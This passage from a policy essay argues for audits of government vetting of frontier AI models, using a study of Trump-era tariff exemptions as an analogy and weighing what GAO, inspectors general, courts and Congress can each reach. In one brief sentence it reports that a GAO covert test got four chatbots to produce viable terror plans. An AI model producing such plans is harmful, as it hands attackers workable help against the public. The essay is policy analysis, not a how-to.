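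Auditors can remove obvious clues to the developer's identity, standardise the layout and mix in answers from other models. After the scoring, they should ask the scorers to guess the developer, and report whether the guesses were much better than chance. They could also use false labels, telling one group of scorers that a set of answers came from Alder and another group that the same answers came from Birch. If the first group rates the answers as more dangerous, the label is the likely cause. The scorers would have to agree beforehand that some labels might be false.

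Removing names from a published report is a different safeguard, which avoids singling out a company but doesn't prevent bias among the people who judge the answers. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested four chatbots that spring and did not disclose which model gave which answers. The GAO also gave each model only one of two scenarios, a bomb or an attack on the economy, so its results would be a poor basis for ranking the companies.

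### Donations and tariff exemptions

Statistics are much more useful when officials make thousands of similar decisions. The Trump administration also imposed tariffs on Chinese goods from July 2018, and companies could again ask for exemptions. The Office of the US Trade Representative, rather than the Commerce Department, decided these requests.

Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, collected 52,747 of these requests and analysed the 7,015 that came from publicly traded companies with complete data, of which officials had approved 14.6%. They used a regression to estimate how the chance of approval varied with each company's political donations and lobbying, relative to its assets. They used spending from the 2016 election cycle, before anyone knew about the tariffs, so companies couldn't have been donating to escape them. The regression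 also controlled for company size, profitability, industry, type of product, and official criteria such as whether the product was available outside China.

A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's donations to Republicans was associated with a 3.94-percentage-point higher chance of approval, while the same increase in donations to Democrats was associated with a 3.40-point lower chance. The official criteria still mattered. The most important was whether a product was strategically important to China, and officials almost never approved products that were. Political spending produced an estimated net 94 extra approvals, on top of about 930. An approval added about $51 million to the median company's market value.

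The penalty for supporting Democrats is the most striking result. Lobbying might win approvals honestly by giving officials useful information, but a donation to the other party has no bearing on whether a product deserves an exemption. The donation pattern also held when the researchers compared companies that requested exemptions for the same product code and got different answers. This comparison resembles matching AI models by score and has a similar weakness, since two products with the same code can still differ.

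The study can't prove that donations caused the decisions, because donors may differ from other companies in ways the data don't capture. The results did hold when the researchers tested several other explanations, such as officials protecting Republican states or large employers. The link with lobbying was weaker and disappeared in some of these tests. The sample leaves out private companies and covers one administration. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers said they were then obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions handled under Joe Biden.

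The same researchers examined 14,671 requests for exemption from the steel and aluminium tariffs that the Commerce Department decided. It approved almost 89% of them, and the researchers found no link between approval and donations or lobbying. They had expected this because the Commerce process was more open and was monitored by an inspector general. That explanation may be right, but the programmes differed in other ways, and the Commerce process was the one with missing reasons and unrecorded meetings. Poor records therefore do not prove favouritism, though they make it much harder to rule out.

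Nobody could repeat the China study on frontier models, because a researcher would need about 1,400 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.94-point difference in approval rates as low as these. Decisions about trusted partners are more promising, because hundreds of organisations might apply for early access to each model. If the government kept a list of applicants and outcomes, an auditor could check whether donors to the president's party got access more often than similar organisations.

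### Who could do the audit

The Commerce Department's inspector general is well placed to start this check. Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2026) covers the department and its bureaus, including the export-control bureau and NIST, where CAISI is based. An inspector general can read internal emails and drafts that outsiders never see. But this one has no authority over the White House or the NSA, which decides which models the June order covers. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did in 2025.

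The GAO works for Congress and can trace a decision across departments. It has a legal right to agency records and can sue for them, although the president can block its access to some. GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2021) reviewed 16 case files on the China tariffs and found that officials had handled multiple requests from the same company inconsistently, and that one file didn't explain the final decision. Sixteen files are too few to estimate how common such faults were, but for a dozen AI models, the GAO could feasibly read every file.

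Agencies don't always cooperate with auditors, however. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) examined what access the administration's cost-cutting teams had to the computer systems of six agencies. Four, including one in the Commerce Department, provided only partial information, and the other two didn't answer GAO's questions about access. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate.

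Courts can order officials to produce documents and testify, but only after somebody sues. Judges reviewing an agency's decision normally rely on the record the agency assembled, unless there are strong signs of bad faith. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 2019, for example, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he had added a citizenship question to the US census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question from the start, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. Dates and messages were enough for the Court to conclude, without statistics, that the stated reason seemed contrived. A company challenging an export-control letter would find it harder to get a court to examine such evidence, because most export-control decisions are exempt from this kind of review.

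Congressional committees can subpoena records too. FedScoop reports that Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator who requested the GAO's chatbot tests, is expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. But the president's opponents have reasons to find bias when they lead a committee, and the president's allies have reasons not to look for it.

Outside researchers have the least access. They can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record high in fiscal 2025. A simple request to the Education Department took 171 days on average. The government has also refused to release any of the 30 records it found about its AI vetting framework. The tariff researchers could do their study because the government had posted the tariff requests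 and decisions online. A vetting law could likewise require officials to publish the dates, scores, reasons and exceptions for every model.

The law should also set the timing of audits, so that nobody has to accuse officials of bias to start one. The GAO could review every hold within 60 days, along with a random sample of cleared models, and send the answers for blind scoring. If an agency failed to hand over the file on a hold still in force, the hold could lapse unless a court extended it.
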